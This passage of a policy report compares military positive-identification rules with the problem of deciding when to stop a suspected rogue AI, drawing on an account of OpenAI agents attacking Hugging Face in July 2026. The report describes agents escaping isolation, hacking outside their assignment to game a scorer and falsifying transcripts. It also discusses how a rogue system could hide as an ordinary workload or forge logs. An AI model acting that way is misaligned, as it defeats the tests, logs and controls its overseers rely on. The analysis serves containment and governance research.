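# Positive Identification Rules in Military Targeting as a Model for Acting Against Rogue AI

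## The question, and the terms it needs

Armed forces have rules on how sure their members must be of a target's identity before attacking, and on what behaviour lets them fire first. Military lawyers use the term positive identification for reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a legitimate military target. Researchers and officials now face a related question about artificial intelligence (AI). How sure must anyone be that an AI system is operating outside the control of the people responsible for it before stopping it? An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard that can be to judge.

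### The attack on Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to a system of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and acts through software tools without step-by-step direction. From a log of more than 17,000 events, staff could tell that a machine was at work, but not which model it was or whose. They considered a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken and an openly downloadable model with no safeguards. Nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, though either explanation would naturally suggest that someone had.

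The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not know this either. According to its technical report on the incident, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in one of OpenAI's own tests, a benchmark of hacking ability named ExploitGym. On 20 July OpenAI's responders connected that activity to the attack when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and an OpenAI host name. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and announced this on 21 July.

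In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a different account of the motive, written with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and the attack seemed to be mainly a way to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging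 Face was outside their assignment.

METR acknowledged the limits of this finding. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it said were often unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications were small trials aimed at the automated scorer and, as far as METR could see, not at human investigators.

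Investigators had to establish whether the attacker was an AI system, whose system it was, whether anybody had ordered the attack, and what the system was after. Hugging Face knew the attacker was an AI system by 16 July, but outsiders were still revising their accounts of its motive on 26 August. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes much the same task in general terms. Investigators need to work out whether somebody ordered the harmful behaviour, or whether the system acted on its own in a way nobody expected, malfunctioned, or was hijacked. Each answer means contacting a different person, and perhaps responding differently.

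### What counts as a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course of action outside the control of the people responsible for it. The system need not be malicious. The July agents fit this definition even though they were, in a sense, still working on a test that OpenAI had set them.

Policy writers more often use the term "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by the US research institute RAND, uses it for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adopts that wording and distinguishes loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary breakdown, because in both of those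 cases authorities can order an owner to act.

Other definitions are much broader or much narrower. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of them and found no agreement. A bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a good deal of faulty software. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". By the time anyone could be sure that a system met this definition, most remedies would have stopped working. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will lead to false alarms, and they propose three degrees instead: deviation, where the harm is limited and fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, where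 containment is difficult and costly but possible; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. The July attack probably counts as deviation.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review from October 2026, proposes a test that leaves out motive. Under this test, control has failed when accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope within the time available. This is attractive after July, when motive was the last thing anyone established. But the test measures whether people can stop a system, and that ability is useful only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents well before 19 July if the right people had understood what was going on.

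### What a defender can do

Containment means any measure that stops or limits a suspect AI system, from suspending one account to cutting off a network. Colgan and colleagues, writing about the United States, arrange the possible responses as a ladder that starts with monitoring.

| Step | Who takes it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
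| Voluntary disconnection from the network, or revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and hosting sites | Many private firms have to act, and one missed path is enough to spoil the effort |
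| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

The most extreme measures include a global internet shutdown, one of the options Vermeer (2025) examined for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

OpenAI's response stayed on the lower steps and still took days, although the company controlled everything involved and had every reason to cooperate. By its own account, its staff began stopping the evaluation shortly after looking into the alert of 19 July, reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models concerned, and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed.

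The higher steps are slower still. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system. They also say that one reason the lower steps might fail is disagreement over whether a system has crossed the threshold, and that a capable system could cause this disagreement by feeding its operators false records.

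### Rules of engagement and the law behind them

Rules of engagement are orders from governments and senior commanders on when, where and how their troops may use force. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes a standing set with the approval of the Secretary of Defense, and commanders supplement it for particular operations. For a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, approves the rules, and a member may place tighter limits on its own contingent.

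The law of armed conflict consists of treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, and customary law that binds all sides in a war. No commander can waive it. Rules of engagement must stay within this law but are often stricter, for political as much as legal reasons. For example, a commander may forbid troops to fire on a house that the law would allow them to attack, because the campaign depends on the goodwill of the people living nearby. A soldier who breaks a rule of engagement has disobeyed an order but has not necessarily broken the law of armed conflict. Governments can change rules of engagement during an operation and usually keep the details secret.

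Two principles of the law recur throughout the subject.

**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian property, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

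Almost none of the steps in the table above would count as an attack in this legal sense. A cloud provider that suspends a customer's account uses no force, and the law of armed conflict does not apply to it. The military rules can offer people dealing with AI only an analogy, and its value depends on whether the underlying problem is similar.

### Two ways to be wrong

Military targeting and action against rogue AI are open to similar errors. A soldier may fire on a farmer, or may hold fire while a bomber walks up to the checkpoint. Someone watching a suspect AI system may shut it down when it was doing its job, or leave it running when it is rogue.

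Both happened in July 2026, although the wrongful block was minor. When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' automated safeguards blocked the material because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The defenders lost those tools during an emergency and finished the work with an open model on their own machines.

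The failure to act was more serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the events from the company's technical report. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had identified the right system but misjudged what its conduct meant. By 5 July responders had found that an intruder held administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within a day agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the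 leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

Being quicker to stop things would have had a drawback for OpenAI, because a company that halts work at every odd signal will mostly halt harmless work. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems behave strangely and ten of them are rogue. An investigator with a low bar for suspicion might stop nine of the rogue systems, along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. With a higher bar, the same investigator might stop only ten harmless systems but also only five rogue ones. These numbers are invented, but wherever rogue and harmless systems can look alike, moving the bar without better evidence reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

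Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed threats. But a rogue system keeps running while that evidence is collected, so waiting does some of the same harm as not acting. If Stix and colleagues are right that repeated false alarms breed scepticism, people will also want more proof the next time.

### The claim, and who has made it

Armies have long dealt with this trade-off under time pressure, with lives at risk whether they act or wait. They have written rules for how much certainty an attack requires, set out exceptions for troops under threat and investigated some of the cases that went wrong. This report examines the claim, based on that record, that military practice shows how much certainty to require before acting against a suspected rogue AI.

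There are reasons to doubt that the military model fits rogue AI. A provider can usually restore a suspended account, but nobody can undo a killing, so a standard designed for killing may be far too demanding for less severe actions. A soldier also identifies a person or a vehicle in a particular place, while an AI system may run as many copies at once under somebody else's credentials. The way armies build their rules, for instance by tying the certainty they demand to the severity of the action, may carry over even if the level of certainty does not.

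A search in autumn 2026 found no published work that sets out a full positive-identification regime for rogue AI. Somani and colleagues reported in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Later work covers some related topics. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, playing the most senior US national security committee, had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, take the phrase "indications and warning" from intelligence work, where it refers to the signs that an attack is coming.

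Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closer to a set of rules. His framework sorts incidents into three classes of severity and separates accidental loss of control, which calls for automatic circuit breakers, from adversarial loss of control, which calls for graduated escalation. Anyone applying it has to decide early whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. In July, that decision would have had to rely on an account of the agents' aims that METR revised five weeks later.

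Baldoni's proposal comes closest to rules of engagement. He starts from a White House memorandum of August 2026 that lets approved US companies carry out specified online surveillance of foreign criminal groups, with written government permission for every operation. For AI emergencies, he suggests that governments set thresholds for intervention in advance. Below a certain limit, providers could take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending a program. Beyond it, public authorities would take the lead, and entering another country's infrastructure would always require a government's authorisation. The proposal settles who may act and how far they may go, but it leaves governments to set the thresholds, including how strong the evidence against a system must be.

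## What positive identification requires

Positive identification, or PID, is a legal judgment as well as an act of recognition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's methodology for estimating collateral damage, quoted in Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, requires the attacker to define the object of attack by its function and location, and to be reasonably certain that it is a lawful military target under both the law of war and the rules of engagement in force.

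### The parts of the definition

The attacker starts by defining an object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) lists five kinds: facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations. The definition must exclude anything that is merely nearby. If a clinic operates inside an enemy base, analysts must record it as a separate facility and assume it is functioning as a clinic unless somebody confirms otherwise.

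Function means what the object is used for now, even if it was built for something else. A school loses its protection when an army uses it to store weapons, though it may look the same from the air. Location ties the description to coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, a strike kills people in the wrong building even when the description of the target is correct. Legal status depends on both the law and the orders in force. Commanders may put a refinery on a restricted list even though it is a lawful target, for instance because burning it would poison a river.

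Reasonable certainty has to cover all of this together. A pilot who is sure a truck is at a certain crossroads but is guessing that it carries rockets does not have PID. How much certainty counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and lawyers disagree about how to express it.

The glossary of the 2015 edition defines PID more narrowly, as identification derived from observing and analysing a target's characteristics by eye, with electronic sensors, with friend-or-foe systems or by other "physics-based" techniques. This definition sets no level of certainty and does not mention the law. A radar operator could meet it by establishing which model of aircraft is approaching, and still not know whether anyone may shoot at it. Hugging Face's staff were in a similar position in July 2026. They could tell from their log that a machine was attacking, but not whose it was or what it was for.

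Even the fuller judgment is not enough to permit an attack. Under the methodology, PID answers only the first of five questions. The other four are whether protected people or objects lie within the weapon's reach, whether a different weapon or method would spare them, how many casualties to expect, and whether the harm would be excessive.

### Identity, status and presence

Suppose an air force wants to kill a named enemy commander, and an informant reports that he is in a farmhouse. Planners need to know whether the man in the farmhouse is the commander, whether they may lawfully attack the commander, and whether he will still be there when the missile lands. These questions are easy to confuse because someone who says "we have him" can seem to have answered all three.

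American rules for counterterrorism strikes illustrate the difference. Under President Obama, forces needed near certainty that the approved target was present. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered this to reasonable certainty. The Just Security article argues that this change could not by itself break the law of armed conflict. If everybody in the farmhouse is an enemy fighter, the law allows the attack whether or not the commander is among them, so requiring his presence is a policy choice. Whether the man on the list is a lawful target is a separate question. Obama's guidance set no standard of certainty for that question and left it to lower-level military rules.

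Planners can therefore correctly identify a man and still be wrong about his status. He may be on their target list only because an informant had a grudge against him, and better cameras do not prevent this kind of mistake.

How well a command can confirm that someone is present depends on how old its information is. Under the 2015 methodology, commands are to use imagery no more than 90 days old when they estimate collateral damage, or 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. That limit may be adequate for the protected objects around a target, which it was written for, but it is far too long for people. A farmhouse can look the same in two photographs taken a month apart even though a different family has moved in.

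### Doubt and verification in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains rules on doubt that bind more than 170 states. The United States has not joined it. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A patrol under fire may have time for only one look through a rifle sight, while a headquarters planning a strike for next week can order more surveillance flights.

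Some doubt usually remains after verification. Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts trace the difference between "consider" and "presume" to the treaty negotiations in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), an article on Articles of War, the academy's law-of-war blog. Diplomats removed "presumed" from Article 50 partly because the treaty uses the word for captured fighters who claim prisoner-of-war status, a claim that a tribunal eventually decides. Several delegations also wanted wording that a soldier could readily understand. Nasu and Watts conclude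 that the negotiators did not intend anything like a courtroom presumption for people on a battlefield.

The treaty's protection also has limits. Both rules apply only in case of doubt, and the United Kingdom has long held that the doubt must be substantial. Article 52(3) does not cover transport or communications facilities, because they do not ordinarily serve civilians alone. Michael Schmitt, another scholar at West Point, argues in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that the negotiators never meant the mere existence of doubt to rule out an attack. He cites the 2003 Galić judgment, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia forbade attacking a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

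The duty to verify requires even an officer who feels sure of a target to take whatever feasible steps would reveal a mistake. This duty probably prevents more mistakes than the rules on doubt do, since people who misidentify a target often feel no doubt.

### The American reversal

In its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, the US Department of Defense denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reasoned that a presumption would demand a degree of certainty that war does not allow, but it still forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues called the denial "clearly mistaken", but the department kept it in that year's revisions.

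On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department warned in a footnote against applying courtroom rules of evidence. In the announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, officials stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance". The department also added a section on verification, with examples such as using surveillance aircraft to look at a target again and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information arrives.

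Supporters of the change argued that it aligned the manual with existing practice. A 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook already told troops, as a matter of policy, to treat people and objects as civilian in case of doubt. The United States had also accepted the wording of Article 52(3) in a treaty on mines and booby traps that it joined in 1999. Schmitt cites the letter that accompanied that treaty to the Senate as describing the obligation as an existing feature of customary law. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual*, reads the letter more cautiously, noting that its statement concerns a general prohibition on indiscriminate use and does not explicitly mention the presumption.

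Nasu and Watts oppose the revision. The treaty's rules apply only in case of doubt, but the American text has no such limit, so they read it as instructing soldiers to treat everyone and everything around them as civilian until they have shown otherwise. They fear that soldiers will hesitate and that critics will more easily accuse them of unlawful killing. They also consider it unsettled whether the presumption is customary law, and point out that the main study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross does not list it among its rules. Another critique, *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), warns that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters.

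In *A Commentary on the Amendments* (Articles of War, 2023), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, welcomes the revision overall but shares some of this unease about the drafting. He thinks the word "presume" could lead readers to confuse the rule for doubtful cases with the basic definition of a civilian.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, has nearly the opposite worry in *What's In a Presumption?*, published in Articles of War. The manual requires commanders to judge in good faith and forbids speculation, but it doesn't specify how much information would overcome the presumption. Similarly, a jury learns little from hearing that the defendant is presumed innocent unless somebody also explains how much proof it takes to convict. Corn thinks the lack of a standard leaves commanders so much discretion that the presumption may amount to nothing.

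Voss's reading seems the most convincing. Under the old text, the commander started with no presumption about the target and needed information showing that it was a military objective. Under the new text, the commander starts by presuming that the target is a civilian, but seems to need the same information. The difference may be psychological, because people who presume a target is protected may weigh weak evidence differently from people who presume nothing. Corn's experience supports the view that little changed, since he never saw officers simply assume that a target was legitimate. All of these writers were writing within weeks of the change, so they could not have had much evidence of its effect on attacks.

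Searches in autumn 2026 found no later amendment to the passage, though one may exist. The institutions around it have changed. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm and may now partly restore it. An Army Times opinion article, *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster*, criticises the US Army for no longer requiring soldiers to take law of war training.

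The definition of PID may also have changed. The 2015 glossary took its wording from the US military's joint targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of that doctrine, which the Pentagon has not released. The revision has new material on civilian harm and a chapter on future targeting with AI. The most recent public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon still defines PID the same way.

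### Fighters who hide among civilians

The American objection to a presumption of civilian status was always partly about incentives. A Joint Chiefs memorandum of 1985 rejected Article 50's rule because it gave extra protection to guerrillas who might benefit from passing as civilians. The 2015 manual repeated the argument and added that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives away from civilians. W. Hays Parks, an influential lawyer for the US Army, complained that the presumption shifted the burden entirely onto the attacker.

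This argument is weaker than it looks, because information can overcome the presumption. If a drone crew watches a fighter bury a bomb, he becomes a lawful target, whatever he is wearing. The presumption helps only fighters about whom the attacker has no useful information, and the 2015 manual already protected them by forbidding attacks based on speculation. Most of the advantage of hiding comes from the principle of distinction itself, because when an army may attack only fighters and military objects, its enemies gain something by looking like neither.

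Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations also do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Dropping the presumption of civilian status would have no effect on a guerrilla who has hidden well and would mainly expose the farmers around him to attack.

The objection still has some merit if soldiers take "presume" to mean that they need proof. Schmitt, who supports the revision, accepts that it could make American forces overly cautious, and hopes that training and rules of engagement will prevent this.

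Hiding among civilians does not always protect a military target. Under the American methodology, civilians who deliberately act as human shields lose their protection, while those whom the enemy has forced or tricked into position keep it. Planners count people of unknown status as involuntary shields. The military target behind the shields remains lawful to attack, but the commander must decide whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. The methodology also covers dual-use targets, such as a power station that serves both an army and a city. Commanders must determine the predominant function of a protected site before they reclassify it, and civilians inside a dual-use facility still count as civilian casualties.

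### What the object is when the suspect is an AI

The officers and lawyers who wrote these rules did not have rogue AI in mind, so applying the rules to it is an inference. The 2015 methodology offers a starting point because it covers virtual entities. Under it, planners may identify a website by its internet address, and should find the physical machines behind it if they can. When they judge how far an effect might spread, they should consider that the number of network links to the next system, or the similarity of the two systems' code, may matter more than a thousand miles of physical distance.

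Someone trying to stop a rogue AI could target several things, including the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and a process (a running program).

| Object | What identifies it | Who else loses out if the defender stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | The machine it runs on and its recorded actions | Anyone relying on that task |
| Account | The customer's name and access keys | Everyone else working through that account |
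| Model weights | A digital fingerprint of the file | Every user of the model |
| Machine | Its network address and physical location | Other customers sharing the hardware |
| Operator | Contracts, payments and staff | People who may themselves be victims |

Suppose 20,000 customers rent access to a company's model. One of them, a freight firm, uses an agent to book lorries. One night, an agent on the firm's account starts collecting passwords from a supplier's network and renting extra servers. Meanwhile, the same weights are summarising notes for a hospital and checking code for a bank.

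If the provider treats the weights as the object, the identification fails on function, because nearly everything the weights are doing is lawful work. The suspicious conduct belongs to one process, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. Shutting down the model would interrupt service to the hospital and the bank, which have nothing to do with the agent. Stopping only the process would avoid this, but the agent may have started other processes with the same access key. The account is probably the best first choice. Suspending it would stop everything the freight firm runs through the provider, a real but limited disruption. The rented servers would have to be identified separately, because whatever runs there may no longer depend on the account.

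Legal status has no exact counterpart. The nearest is authorisation, meaning whether somebody responsible for the agent has permitted what it is doing. The provider can telephone the freight firm to ask, an option a soldier usually lacks. If a manager there says she ordered a security test, the agent is not rogue, although the supplier may still have a complaint against her. If she knows nothing about it, either the agent is acting on its own or a thief has the firm's key. The provider can suspend the key without knowing which, but it should find out before telling its other customers that the model is dangerous.

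How much identification is needed therefore depends on the action. In July 2026 Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had used them. It could do this safely because the credentials were its own and clearly compromised. OpenAI needed to connect the attack to a particular test before it could stop the agents at their source.

Sometimes the weights will be the right thing to identify. If the provider found agents collecting passwords on a dozen unrelated accounts, the most likely explanation would be something in the model. OpenAI eventually withdrew the whole model in July, though it overlooked another version at first. Suspecting every copy because of what some copies did resembles attacking people because they belong to a hostile force, which military lawyers handle under separate rules.

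Presence is harder to establish for an AI than for the commander in the farmhouse, who can be in only one place. An agent can finish, restart elsewhere or run in several places at once, so a provider may correctly identify and stop a process with little effect. Identification therefore has to include checking afterwards whether the agent is still running. In July, revoking their credentials kept OpenAI's agents off the internet only briefly.

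### An AI posing as an ordinary workload

Providers have good reason to presume that an unfamiliar workload is harmless, because nearly all of them are and wrongful shutdowns harm customers. The treaty would be a poor source for that presumption, because a data centre serving thousands of customers is closer to the communications facilities that Article 52(3) leaves out than to a house or a school.

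A capable rogue system could exploit this by running on a valid account, using modest amounts of computing power and doing some real work. The American presumption holds until the available information indicates otherwise, so the better a system hid that information, the more firmly it would be protected. Guerrillas benefit in the same way, but they cannot edit drone footage, whereas an AI agent may be able to write to the logs that investigators rely on. METR found that some of the July agents falsified their own transcripts, although apparently only to fool the test's automated scorer.

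For this reason the duty to verify matters more than the presumption. Verification is most useful when it draws on evidence outside the suspect's control, such as the network carrier's own records, the electricity meter or a conversation with the customer. An attempt at disguise can also be evidence. Civilian clothes prove nothing about a person, because civilians wear them, but the operator of an ordinary workload has no reason to forge a log entry or misstate the workload's purpose. Because criminals who steal computing time also do these things, forgery cannot establish that a rogue AI is at work, but it would usually justify suspending the account.

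The presumption also restricts less than its critics suggest. Nasu and Watts ask whether soldiers who must presume that a person is a civilian may still aim at him or measure the range. They probably may, because the text forbids only making him the object of attack. A provider could likewise presume that a workload is ordinary while sampling its traffic, asking the account holder to prove who they are, or moving the workload to a part of the network with fewer outside connections, but it would need evidence before deleting the customer's data. Under such a rule, hiding would help a rogue system much less than it helps a guerrilla, although lawful customers would have to put up with the checks.

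Hiding in a protected place can still help a rogue system after investigators have identified it. Suppose investigators are certain that a rogue system is running on a hospital's server, alongside the patient records. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital that an army misuses loses its protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it. Warning the hospital would give its staff time to move the records, but it would also give the system time to leave if the system can read the hospital's email.

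## How sure is sure enough

The US definition of positive identification doesn't specify whether an officer who is 70 per cent sure of a target is sure enough. A cloud provider has the same problem when it suspects that a customer's AI system has gone rogue. Whenever it decides whether to suspend an account, it applies some threshold of certainty, even if nobody has written it down.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

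American forces adopted positive identification (PID) for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as a practical way to apply the principle of distinction. Pilots in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were already under a similar rule that forbade them to release a weapon at a target they could not positively identify. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the term has caused confusion. They have taught the rules to American and allied troops, and they think the word "positive" leads people to imagine a fixed threshold, when the certainty the law requires depends on the circumstances. Commanders also use PID in rules of engagement to impose stricter checks than the law does, so troops may mistake a policy for a legal duty.

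One of these stricter policies, the Obama administration's 2013 rules for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Just Security points out that the second condition can be read in two ways. It may apply only to bystanders, once planners have settled who the target is. Or it may also apply to the person targeted, since nobody can be nearly certain that a strike will kill no civilians without being nearly certain that this person is not one. On that reading, the condition also sets a standard for identifying the target.

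The same article plays down the difference between the two phrases. "Near certainty" has no long-established meaning, while "reasonable certainty" can cover anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The article argues that the law sometimes requires the higher end of that range, whatever the current policy. If a commander is far from any battlefield and has plentiful intelligence, weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no threat to his own people, it would be unreasonable to attack without a very high level of certainty.

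This is persuasive, but it makes "reasonable certainty" hard to use as a check on anyone. Israel said that its forces in Gaza in 2014 attacked only with reasonable certainty, "based on reliable intelligence". An outsider who accepts that statement still does not know how much evidence the forces had.

### What the lawyers propose

John Merriam, a US Army lawyer quoted in Just Security, objects to tying reasonableness to certainty because he thinks it makes a flexible standard sound like a fixed amount of evidence. At a high headquarters, with surveillance aircraft and time to refine the picture, reasonableness "may very well approach certainty". A soldier or small-unit leader with little time and few sources can act reasonably with much less. Merriam's standard can accommodate decisions as fast as the one described in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*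 (Corn, 2012), which cites a Marine battalion commander who said the decision to fire takes about three seconds, one for "Can I" and two for "Should I".

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in its 2009 guidance on civilians who join in fighting. Attackers need as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The committee lists three factors in particular: the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people and objects. These factors are sensible, but the guidance gives no method for combining them. Two officers could agree about all three and still make opposite decisions, and an investigator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

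International law on cyber operations is no more exact. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of that law, calls the question of how much doubt protects a person from attack "unsettled". For objects normally in civilian use, its experts agreed only that an attacker needs reasonable grounds, after a careful assessment, to conclude that the enemy is using them for military purposes.

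Corn wants a firmer standard, as his later criticism of the American presumption of civilian status shows. In 2012 he proposed a scheme based on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under it, a police officer who reasonably suspects that someone is armed and dangerous may pat down their outer clothing, but needs much stronger grounds to search a home. The law is less tolerant of mistakes when the intrusion is more serious. Corn argues that the information required for an attack should increase in the same way. Schmitt and Schauss summarise the four levels he proposes.

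| Target | Standard Corn proposes | Rough meaning in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops and equipment | Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that justify a brief stop |
| Objects normally in civilian use | Probable cause | A fair probability, enough for an arrest or a search warrant |
| Civilians taking a direct part in fighting | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable |

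Corn does not want criminal law to govern battle, and he accepts that any test will depend on the good faith of whoever applies it. His scheme is attractive because an army could teach it before a deployment. A soldier cannot weigh three factors in a few seconds, but can remember that attacking a man with a shovel requires more evidence than attacking a man in enemy uniform.

The scheme ignores how much harm the target could do if spared. Corn sets the same standard for a civilian who seems to be joining in the fighting whether he may be carrying a message or driving a truck bomb towards a hospital. Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed levels of certainty and argue, by analogy with proportionality, that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. On their account, an attack is lawful when the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving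 it, is greater than the harm from a mistake, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Schmitt and Schauss split the probability of achieving the effect into three parts: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the weapon will kill or damage it, and how closely the death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent commander may achieve little if his deputy takes over the next morning, unless the attacker only needs a few hours of confusion. Schmitt and Schauss intend this as a way of thinking and repeatedly warn against putting numbers into it.

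Adil Haque, a law professor, has the strictest view. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, he requires at least what he calls reasonable belief for every attack. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. For example, two pieces of gossip that he is a target and one that he is protected might meet the first requirement but not the second.

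Above this minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on what happens if the attacker holds back. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, he should fire only if he is reasonably convinced, the highest of Haque's three levels, that they are insurgents. If he thinks they are about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, reasonable confidence is enough. If he thinks they are about to attack many more people, reasonable belief is enough. Haque's reason is that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

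Schmitt and Schauss complain that Haque's minimum brings philosophy into the law, and they are right that states never agreed to it. But their own account needs a minimum more than they acknowledge. If a target's value can always make up for doubt, an attacker could strike a sufficiently important target on almost no evidence. They accept that the law rules out attacks based on speculation, but this is a lower minimum than Haque's. It could still allow attacks on evidence too weak to justify a belief, which leaves a good deal of room for terrible mistakes.

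### The rule behind a sliding scale

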